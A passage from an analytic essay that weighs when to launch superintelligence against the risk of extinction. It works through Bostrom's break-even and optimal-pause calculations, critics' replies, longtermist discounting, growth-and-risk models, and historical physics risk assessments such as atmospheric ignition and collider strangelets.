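The top row repeats the 97 percent figure because the formula reduces to the break-even risk when *λ* is zero. A risk that high is worth taking only if waiting can never lower it. If safety research makes substantial progress, the best time to launch is when the risk is much lower, and a person who launches earlier loses years of expected life. The best wait is longest when the risk is high and falls slowly. For example, if the risk is 99 percent and falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 58 years.

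The model overstates the harm of delay. With a hazard rate of 1 in 40, 2.5 percent of people, or about 205 million, die in each year of waiting. The true number is about 63 million, less than 0.8 percent of the population, which matches the paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most of today's population is young, so most of the deaths are decades away. A decision to wait one more year should depend on how many people will die in that year. With *m*₀ at 0.8 percent, the optimal launch under the formula comes after about 20 years, at a risk of about 6 percent, instead of after nine years at 19 percent. The right answer for this example lies between the two, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older.

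### Discounting, happiness and the value of later years

Pure time discounting at 3 percent a year weakens the case for haste. It reduces the value of 1,400 expected years to about 33 and of 40 expected years to about 18, so the break-even risk for an immediate launch falls from 97 to 44 percent. The earlier example of a 3 percent fade gave a break-even risk of 30 percent because it assumed that everyone lives exactly 40 more years, while in Bostrom's model many people die sooner. For a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If a 50 percent risk could never be reduced, people who discount at this rate should never accept it, though without discounting they should accept it immediately.

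A better life after success shortens the wait. If it is twice as good as present life, the wait in the same example drops from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1. Further improvement makes little difference. Even an infinitely good life would justify launching only after about three and a half years, when the risk had fallen to 34 percent. When life after success would be far better than life now, people should mainly try to maximise their chance of getting it, and a safer launch does that. So the lifelong bliss that Pearce hopes for, however intense, would not by itself justify launching today at a 50 percent risk.

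Impatience can therefore lengthen or shorten the wait. If life after success is longer but no better, people who discount the future more steeply should wait longer, because they value the extra centuries less. If it is also twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people also want the better life sooner.

Bostrom next considers that each extra year may be worth less than the one before. He applies a curvature γ of 0.26 to quality-adjusted life-years, a middle value from health economists' estimates. The values of 1 to 3 in Jones's table are not comparable because they describe the curvature for consumption. With Bostrom's curvature, doubling a person's remaining life makes it about 1.67 times as good. Such a person would refuse a coin flip between a doubled lifespan and immediate death, as Bostrom thinks most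 people would. With discounting and a doubled quality of life still included, the wait in the example lengthens from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the launch happens at a risk of 21 percent.

The "full cup" view, which holds that years after seventy add little, would lengthen the wait much more. Giving priority to the worse off would shorten it, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from the risk and many of them cannot wait.

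### Why the pause should come late

Safety research is unlikely to proceed at a constant pace. Until someone builds a general AI, meaning one that could be developed into a superintelligence, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine the system itself under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects progress to be rapid at first in that stage, then to slow once researchers have solved the easier problems.

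In one of his scenarios, general AI is five years away, and a starting risk of 50 percent falls by 5 percent a year, to 39 percent by the time the system exists. Research then reduces the risk to 27 percent in the first four months and to 20 percent over the following year. After that, it falls by 5 percent a year, and later by 2 percent. The best pause in this scenario is 16 months. Across the eight scenarios he considers, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 percent ranges from just under four months to about four years.

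If people could also choose how fast to reach general AI, the model implies that they should get there quickly and then pause before launching it, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario, they should build it immediately, pause for 16 months and launch at a risk of 26 percent, instead of launching five years later at 20 percent.

The result depends heavily on the schedule he assumes. The best pause is repeatedly just under four months, 16 months or a little over six years, exactly the points where he assumes research slows down. If the productive period lasted five years instead of 16 months, the best pause would often be longer. The model also assumes that the late research goes just as well however hastily people have built the system, which weakens the advice to hurry. A month of work on the finished system is plausibly worth more than a month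 of work beforehand, which is a good reason to save a limited pause until late but a much weaker reason to reach that stage sooner.

Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than fixing a date in advance. Bostrom models a system whose true risk is unknown and could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Each time research cuts the risk by a fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Such a test can expose a very dangerous system, but it can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In another, good test results bring the launch forward by two years on average, at a slightly higher risk. Expected utility rises by less than 4 percent in every scenario. A sensible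 plan would therefore specify what evidence should trigger a launch, and the people in charge would have to be willing to stop if the evidence was bad.

### How a pause can fail

All these calculations treat the launch date as a dial that somebody can turn. Nobody has such a dial, and Bostrom lists many ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could make matters worse:

- A pause that comes too early looks pointless, so people will not agree to another when they need it. If they ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, they will stop listening to those who warned them.
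- Regulators produce paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the danger.
- Developers continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, or the work moves into military programmes that the rules exempt.
- Governments cheat, accuse one another of cheating, or compete harder because the campaign has shown them how much is at stake.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends, and people have had no time to get used to weaker systems.
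- Enforcement requires an apparatus of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.
- A recession makes people more hostile to one another, some campaigners turn to violence, or AI companies close ranks against safety researchers.
- The world remains exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that a more advanced AI could have reduced.
- A short moratorium becomes permanent.

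The last of these could happen without anyone intending it. A swimmer who dreads cold water may decide every day to go in, then hesitate at the edge. Even if nobody is inconsistent in this way, each new group of decision-makers might be too young and healthy to be in a hurry.

One LessWrong reader objected that most of the list describes pauses that have failed, and that none of this makes racing ahead safer. The reader added that governments control nuclear materials without a global dictatorship, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. The comparison is fair as long as dangerous research needs such data centres. But anyone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider the chance that the result will be a bad one. Because Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on the list, the list cannot show that pausing would do more harm than good. He also accepts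 that a failed campaign might still bring in more money for safety research.

The risks of a pause also depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but might militarise the work. A strictly enforced international ban would avoid some of that danger but would be the most likely to become permanent. He also suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

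Bostrom says the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, but in his models the best pause is often 16 months or more. A company acting alone could pause for the first, most productive months but not for the year after them, so even the modest pause he favours would usually need an agreement between competitors or governments.

### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Bostrom's LessWrong post that people want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy children, a world they understand and a world that does not end. In real surgery the patient's wishes matter, but in the paper a planner seems to choose the date from their medical statistics. Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for speeding up.

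Bostrom conceded that the last point was plausible. He wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could have a place in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share influence over a decision. Analysing the consequences for a patient does not take the decision away from them. Love for one's children is a reason to wait, but he thinks it is roughly offset by love for ageing parents, which is a reason to hurry.

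The wish for the world to survive does not cancel out in this way, because hardly anyone wants it to end. People alive today have this wish, so even a person-affecting view can count it. Suppose someone values the world's survival as much as all their own remaining years. Without discounting, success is then worth 1,440 years and the status quo 80, and the break-even risk falls only from 97 to 94 percent. With 3 percent discounting, it falls from 44 to 28 percent, so the wish makes a large difference only when the extra centuries count for less.

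Concern for later generations has a greater effect on the best date. The reader who found the misprint also calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction drops from about 19 percent to 6 percent. Waiting a decade too long does people little harm by Bostrom's standard, so a modest concern for anything else can justify a later date than he recommends.

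Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a harsher criticism in the same discussion, comparing the person-affecting view to that of someone who wants to keep living and does not mind killing others to do so. He argued that if earlier generations had followed the same analysis, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

A tiny chance of success would not have justified the gamble, because a person with 40 years left should gamble them for 1,400 only if the chance is above 3 percent. But Habryka's point holds for any chance above that. If people in the year 1000 had had a 10 percent chance of success and a 90 percent chance of extinction, the simple model would have favoured the gamble, and very probably nobody born since would have lived. A defender of the person-affecting view can reply that those people would never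 have existed to miss their lives. Anyone who is glad that medieval people had no such option must reject that reply, or hold that life expectancy was the wrong thing for them to maximise.

Bostrom answered that voters and governments take an even narrower view, since they care little about people in distant millennia and not much about living foreigners. They spend far more on comforts for the present population than on storing nuclear waste safely, and they leave debts to their descendants. He added that his older papers had taken the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments decide, and that philosophers commonly work out what follows from a position without endorsing it. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction so long as everyone now alive is happy. He seems right, because a government that leaves debts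 to future generations would still be appalled at the prospect of human extinction.

Habryka also complained that the paper often drops its qualifications, and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, develops this complaint. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown reckless advice as merely the output of a calculation. Häggström holds researchers responsible for choosing to publish the half of the analysis about existing people now and postponing the other half to a future that may never come. He predicts that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000, most would not even say 1 percent and would think you had lost your mind. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent.

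Häggström cites no survey for that prediction. His most alarming example, an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk, is in the paper, but it holds only if safety research never progresses and nobody discounts the future. With progress of 10 percent a year, the best choice in the same table is to wait more than 15 years. His complaint about presentation is fairer. The paper says it does not support any particular policy, but it ends with a motto policymakers can easily remember, and its abstract calls surgery the right comparison without adding that this depends on ignoring future generations.

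Some writers, including Barnett (2026), accept the conclusion without such reservations. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, published a few weeks before the paper, defends acceleration by the benefits he expects for billions of people alive today, including faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. Barnett observes that outside debates about AI, people almost never ask him to consider the next billions of years. That is true of most decisions, but very few of them could end the human species. When one might, as with nuclear war, philosophers and ordinary people do raise the question.

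Another defender of the paper argued on LessWrong that a pause would harm everyone whose cure it delayed, just as a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient. A critic replied that slowing medical research withholds a benefit, while the disease does the harm. The gunman example is persuasive against that reply, since it matters to patients that someone is forcibly keeping them from treatment. But the example leaves out the danger to everyone else. If the operation had a serious chance of killing everyone in the hospital, few people would blame the person who stopped it. The defender agreed that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, and so did not rely on the high risks in Bostrom's tables.

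### Other ways to live longer

Superintelligence might not be the only way to stop ageing. If ordinary medicine can achieve part of this, people lose less by waiting, just as a patient should be slower to accept a dangerous operation if a safe drug may soon become available. The waiting formula shows how much this matters for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Life expectancy without superintelligence | Break-even risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait |
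|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 97% | 19% | 9 years |
| 80 years | 94% | 10% | 15 years |
| 400 years | 71% | 1.7% | 32 years |
| 1,400 years | 0% | 0% | For ever |

In the second row, medicine doubles the years people have left. The break-even risk barely changes, but the risk they should finally accept falls by almost half. If medicine achieved everything expected of the superintelligence, no risk would be worth taking for a longer life.

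Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a longer wait, even before anyone received it. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence and face a lower risk of dying than they now face in ten. In his fuller models they should still launch superintelligence eventually, because he assumes that it would also make life twice as good. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50 percent, cutting the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds lengthens the best pause from 16 months to about six years. With a discount rate of 1.5 instead of 3 percent, the best pause is 15 years.

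He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, which one LessWrong reader called "a glaring omission". Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that people now alive will reach a life expectancy of 1,400 years without superintelligence. Refusing superintelligence then gives them an expected 0.2 × 1,400 + 0.8 × 40, or 312 years, and the break-even risk falls from 97 to 78 percent. If the chance is one in two, it falls to 49 percent. In the first case, the disease in the surgery comparison is still fatal for most people, but the patient has much more to lose by operating now.

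In his replies, Bostrom wrote that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but that it has been slow so far. He thought AI well short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause as late as possible. That possibility is also a reason to apply existing AI to ageing before launching anything more dangerous.

One reader suggested cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Anyone who would accept a high risk of extinction for a small chance of a very long life has at least as good a reason to try cryonics, and its failure would kill nobody else. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods preserve people well enough for later revival, yet almost nobody signs up.

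## How does the answer change when future generations count?

More than twenty years before he compared superintelligence to surgery, Bostrom gave nearly the opposite advice because he was counting everyone who might ever live. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with the light of distant suns, which goes unused when it could be supporting happy lives.

### What a second of delay costs

The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom uses estimates that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ human lives at a time. Each century of delay in settling it would prevent about that many lives, or 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, Bostrom also considers ten billion biological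 humans around each star, in which case delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should focus on making technology safe, even though these figures seem to favor speeding it up above almost everything else, because delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future and extinction loses all of it. His maxim for utilitarians is "Minimize existential risk!" If the settled future lasts one billion years, starting a year late loses a billionth of it, while one extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it in expectation, or ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

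The number of lives does not affect this result. With 10¹³ lives a second instead of 10²⁹, the losses from delay and extinction shrink in the same proportion. The result holds as long as the future is vastly longer than any delay people could cause.

### One gamble, two standards

Someone who cares only about people now alive would draw a different conclusion from the same facts, as Bostrom saw in 2003. Extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of these people, a disaster "in the same big ballpark" as poverty and disease. It would also take away their chance of living long enough to share in the settlement of space, a chance that Bostrom thought nobody could confidently put below 1 percent. They can share in it only if humanity survives and settles space within their lifetimes, so they have to balance safety against speed.

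By the 2026 figures, if success gives everyone alive another 1,360 years, the break-even risk is 97 percent when only those people count. It falls to about one in 700,000 when future generations also count, assuming that humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for a billion years and that success adds nothing to the lives of later generations. A catastrophe would then destroy a billion years of human life, against a gain of 1,360 years.

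Much of that difference comes from assuming that later generations gain nothing, but a cure for ageing would presumably benefit them too. If the technology made every future year twice as good, and humanity could get it only by taking this gamble, the break-even risk would be 50 percent however long the future lasted. Jones's cutoff of over 90 percent with very little discounting also depends on the gain lasting through the whole future. Counting future generations therefore gives no general reason to refuse a dangerous technology for ever, but it does give a very strong reason to wait while waiting makes the technology safer, since later generations lose almost nothing from the delay.

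### Should later lives count for less?

Pure time discounting would overturn this advice. At 1 percent a year, a billion-year future is worth only 100 years of the present. If the risk is already low, reducing it by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about one year rather than ten million. Bostrom says the waste would still be enormous with some discounting. That may be so, but the length of delay that a given gain in safety justifies is far more sensitive to discounting.

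Many philosophers reject pure time discounting because they think the date of someone's suffering doesn't affect how much it matters. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, one death today is as bad as 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. By the same reasoning, someone in 1526 would have been right to let two million people alive today die in order to save one neighbour.

Defenders can reply that hardly anyone lives as if all generations counted equally, and that a society that did might have to sacrifice most of what it enjoys for its descendants. Bostrom mentions a further, technical problem in a note. If present actions could affect infinitely many people, a utilitarian who discounts nothing may be unable to compare the totals.

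Partiality is a more attractive defence. Most people think it is acceptable to care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps it is also acceptable to care more about their own century than about remote ones. This can explain why a woman puts her grandchildren before people in the year 4000. But it does not support a fixed yearly rate, because it gives her no reason to put people in the year 4000 before people in the year 5000, who are equally strangers to her.

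A future benefit can also count for less because it may never arrive. Hardly anyone objects to this kind of discounting, and opponents of the astronomical argument may need no other kind.

### When high risk makes the future short

The philosopher David Thorstad develops this idea in *High risk, low reward*. He addresses people who believe both that humanity is in great danger and that reducing the danger has astronomical value. Many of them accept strong longtermism. He quotes Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who define this as the view that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

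If humanity faces the same yearly extinction risk *r* forever, its expected future is about 1/*r* years, or 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1 percent. Reducing the immediate danger of extinction by one percentage point is then worth 1 percent of those 1,000 years, so it justifies a delay of about ten years.

Thorstad works in centuries. If each century has value *v* and carries an extinction risk *r*, the expected value of the future is

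*v* × (1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth only four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without changing later risks, is worth *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century, so even eliminating it is worth no more than one century. Halving a 20 percent risk is worth the same as halving a 2 percent risk, because it prevents ten times as much risk but protects a future only a tenth as long.

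Even when value grows faster, reducing the risk to humanity is worth far less if pessimists are right that the risk is high. Suppose the value of a century rises with the square of the number of centuries elapsed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 49,950 times the value of the present century if the risk is 0.2 percent a century, but only 4.5 times if it is 20 percent.

Continuing danger also makes the gamble less valuable to people alive today. A 20 percent risk of catastrophe each century is about 0.22 percent a year. If the technology did not lower this risk, people who no longer aged could expect to live about 340 more years instead of 1,400, because a later catastrophe would probably kill them before anything else did. Their break-even risk would fall from 97 to 89 percent.

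A reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, questions whether the continuing risk is so high. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent a year, but another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. Uncertainty about which rate is right also makes the expected future longer. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally likely, the expected future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500, which is three times as long as the average of the two rates would suggest. The reply also quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. Even a 1 percent chance of that would make the expected future at least ten million years long, although people disagree about how much weight small chances of vast value should have in a decision.

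### A time of perils

Humanity can last a billion years only if the yearly risk of extinction becomes extremely small. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that technological civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it, and that those that survive become much safer.

Thorstad agrees that this would restore much of the value of preventing a catastrophe now, if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. (His text says 160, but that is the figure for a later risk of 0.01 percent, as his table correctly shows.) If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century, because humanity has only about a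 1 percent chance of surviving that long. He compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day, for whom it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts one weekend, but who would do better to enjoy the time left if it lasts a year.

The risk may not fall at all, since pessimists blame it on powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and argues that even uniting all nations would do too little. China and India each contain more than 15 percent of the world's people, so a world government would be responsible for less than seven times as many people as either country is now, while the argument requires a far larger drop in risk. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but those are a small part of the danger, and terrorists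 able to kill everyone on Earth with a virus could probably get it to Mars.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. This is the most important possibility for the present gamble, because the technology that might destroy humanity would then also be its best protection against other dangers.

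### Can growth make the world safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect a safer future. They distinguish state risk, which comes from living with existing technologies, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones.

Suppose the only risk is state risk, which depends on the level of technology. If progress stopped forever, the yearly risk would never fall, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in disaster. Faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level. This raises the chance of reaching safety if more advanced technology eventually brings it, but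 otherwise a catastrophe is certain however fast progress goes.

Wealth makes eventual safety more likely, because richer people will give up more consumption for protection. The yearly risk can therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if the curvature γ is above 1 and a richer society can lower the risk without consuming less than before. Aschenbrenner warned in his original 2020 draft that under less favourable assumptions, nobody may be able to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

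In their main example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the present risk is about 0.1 percent a year. The risk rises for roughly another 25 years before it falls, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Leaping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Even that is a huge benefit on Bostrom's impersonal standard, but it does not justify a large gamble, because a leap that carried a one-off extinction risk above 1.1 percent would reduce the overall chance of survival.

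Faster growth does not reliably reduce transition risk. If each discovery carries a fixed risk, making discoveries faster leaves the total risk unchanged, and making no more would be safest. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, quotes a passage from the December 2025 version of the paper about cases in which rushing increases the risk. In those cases the safest growth rate can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The article treats this as an argument against slowing down, but if there is a safest rate, the world may already be exceeding it.

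The hopeful result also depends on good policy. Thorstad objects that safety is a global public good, so each country would rather leave others to pay for it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion that began in 2019, one commenter argued that governments afraid of conquest will pursue dangerous technology however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner add that an AI's values might become fixed before anyone recognised the danger, and people might then never take the necessary precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They do not oppose strict rules for dangerous technologies, since growth helps in their model partly by bringing such rules sooner.

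### When should humanity take a one-off risk?

A superintelligence that might kill everyone at launch, but would otherwise end all later danger, involves both kinds of risk. Bostrom's 2026 paper summarises a simple timing model for this choice by Binder. Humanity faces a background extinction risk of *μ* a year while it waits, and the launch risk *P* falls as research continues. The chance of surviving *t* years and then launching safely is

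e^(−*μt*) × (1 − *P*).

Humanity should wait until the yearly percentage improvement in its chance of a safe launch has fallen to the background risk, *μ*. If the chance of an unsafe launch, *P*, falls at a constant rate *λ*, this happens when *P* = *μ*/(*λ* + *μ*).

Bostrom's formula for living people has nearly the same form as the impersonal one, but it uses the yearly chance that a person dies instead of the yearly chance that humanity dies out. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait for living people, without discounting, is 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 19 percent. The impersonal standard gives much longer waits unless the background risk to humanity is very high.

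| Background extinction risk per year | Launch once risk is down to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years |
| 0.0001% (roughly Ord's estimate for natural causes) | 0.001% | 103 years |

The longest waits assume that researchers can keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year for a century, which is hard to believe. If they could make no progress, launching immediately would be best under the formula at any risk short of certainty, because a constant background risk will eventually destroy humanity anyway. This result depends on giving no value to the years before extinction. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity could expect another 1,000 years without the launch, and these are worth something even if a successful launch would bring far more.

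The model also shows why governments might launch too early. A government that fears defeat in war faces a higher yearly risk than humanity does, so it would accept a more dangerous launch than is good for everyone.

### Is faster science worth the danger?

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to science as a whole. Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. The pause would eventually leave people slightly less healthy than they would have been, with incomes about 0.25 percent lower in every later year. It would also delay by a year the time, perhaps around 2038, when small groups can engineer extremely deadly viruses.

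Clancy bases the estimate of this danger on a forecasting tournament. The participants included up to 89 superforecasters, who have good records at predicting shorter-term events, and 14 biosecurity experts. The two groups exchanged arguments but still disagreed widely.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
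| Pausing is better if the long-run future is worth more than | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

The last row measures the future in years of the present world population's well-being. The lower figure in each range comes from a more realistic model of how science improves health.

Without the chance of extinction, faster science is clearly worthwhile. The added mortality would have to reach 0.13 to 0.15 percent a year to cancel its benefits, more than three times the experts' estimate. Extinction changes the result because the benefits of one year of science are fairly small compared with the whole future. In the more realistic model, they are worth about eight to eleven days of the world's present well-being. A 1-in-4,400 chance of losing everything would cancel those benefits if the future is worth more than about a century of well-being at that level.

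The answer can therefore depend on the discount rate. If the population stays constant and incomes grow by 1 percent a year, discounting at 0.2 percent makes the future worth about 1,750 years of present well-being. That is enough to favour the pause under the experts' forecast but far too little under the superforecasters', where the discount rate would have to be about 0.05 percent or lower. Someone who expects a billion good years and does not discount them should prefer the pause under either forecast, provided it lowers the total risk.

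Counting future generations might not change the answer, because pausing science might not make them safer. The discoveries that terrorists need may already be in print, so a pause would not delay the danger. Science may also end the dangerous period, so a pause would delay the protection as well as the threat. Clancy points out that researchers turned to Covid-19 very quickly, and that even the experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic will fall after 2050, from 0.41 to 0.13 percent.

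Clancy thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the superforecasters are nearer the truth than the experts. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher estimates for disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, which suggests that they are pessimistic in general. If the experts are right, Clancy sees a 50 percent chance that it is too late for a pause to help, and a 50 percent chance that faster science would reduce the extinction risk. Multiplying 25, 50 and 50 percent gives about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the danger. Clancy concludes that governments and donors should generally pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

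Clancy acknowledges that a 6 percent chance could still justify the pause if the possible loss is large enough. Six percent of the experts' yearly extinction risk is about 0.0014 percent. If we count only that danger, the pause would be better for anyone who values the future at more than about 2,000 years of present well-being, as most people who care about later generations probably do. But Clancy also estimates an equal chance that faster science would make a dangerous world safer. If the possible reduction in risk is as large as the possible increase, the two cancel, and the ordinary benefits to health and income favour going ahead without a pause.

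## Can the probabilities be known well enough to use?

Clancy's verdict on faster science depended partly on which group of forecasters to believe, since the groups' estimates of the yearly extinction risk differ by a factor of about 140. A break-even risk is useful only if we can tell whether the actual risk is above or below it. Physicists have had to make this judgement about experiments that might conceivably have destroyed the world, and they had far better theories than anyone has for AI.

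### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues on the American atomic bomb project what an explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, while Hans Bethe worked on the problem. In an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and thought this finding had quickly convinced Teller.

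Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that a nuclear fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy. Fast electrons give off most of the lost energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. To be safe, the physicists exaggerated the gain by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused far more readily than was likely and that each fusion released the largest usable amount of energy. They then divided the loss by the gain to get a "safety factor", and the fire goes out as long as this stays above 1.

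The safety factor shrinks as the air gets hotter. It falls to only about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees, according to the report's abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* But a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, where the margin is much wider. When the first bomb went off, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and this was the calculation's weak point. Physicists measured it in the 1950s, with an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge, and found that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed. Wiescher says in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024) that people in the early test programme "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", though in hindsight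 the models were pretty good.

The famous figure of three in a million from this episode is probably worthless. It comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Compton told her it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Yet she also reported that he would have stopped the project only if the chance of vaporising the Earth exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Bethe later replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

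In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced the figure of three in a million, since the 1946 report contains no estimate of this kind. When he enquired in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that he did give the figure and considered such a risk roughly the most anyone should accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths. The story is still a poor precedent for accepting a small risk of extinction, because the physicists who best understood the calculation did not think they were taking such a risk.

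### A collider and the survival of the stars

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start colliding gold nuclei at record energies. Some people feared that the collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might attract and absorb nuclei until it had consumed the planet.

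Physicists could not test this safely, but similar collisions happen constantly in nature. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the laboratory's own safety review, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues calculated that fast iron nuclei from space have hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times. The Moon has survived, but the argument has a gap. A strangelet made on the Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up at its next collision, while one made in a collider, where two beams meet head-on, might come almost to rest and survive.

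Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close the gap by considering particles that meet head-on in space:

1. Slow strangelets from such collisions would collect in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars.
2. A strangelet would destroy its star in an explosion resembling a supernova.
3. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding half as many again.
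4. The chance that a single collision makes a dangerous strangelet is therefore below 1 in 10¹⁹.

At 20 billion collisions a year, this limits the risk to two in a billion a year, or two in 100 million over the collider's planned ten-year run. Dar and colleagues called the bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that the machine could safely run for 500 million years.

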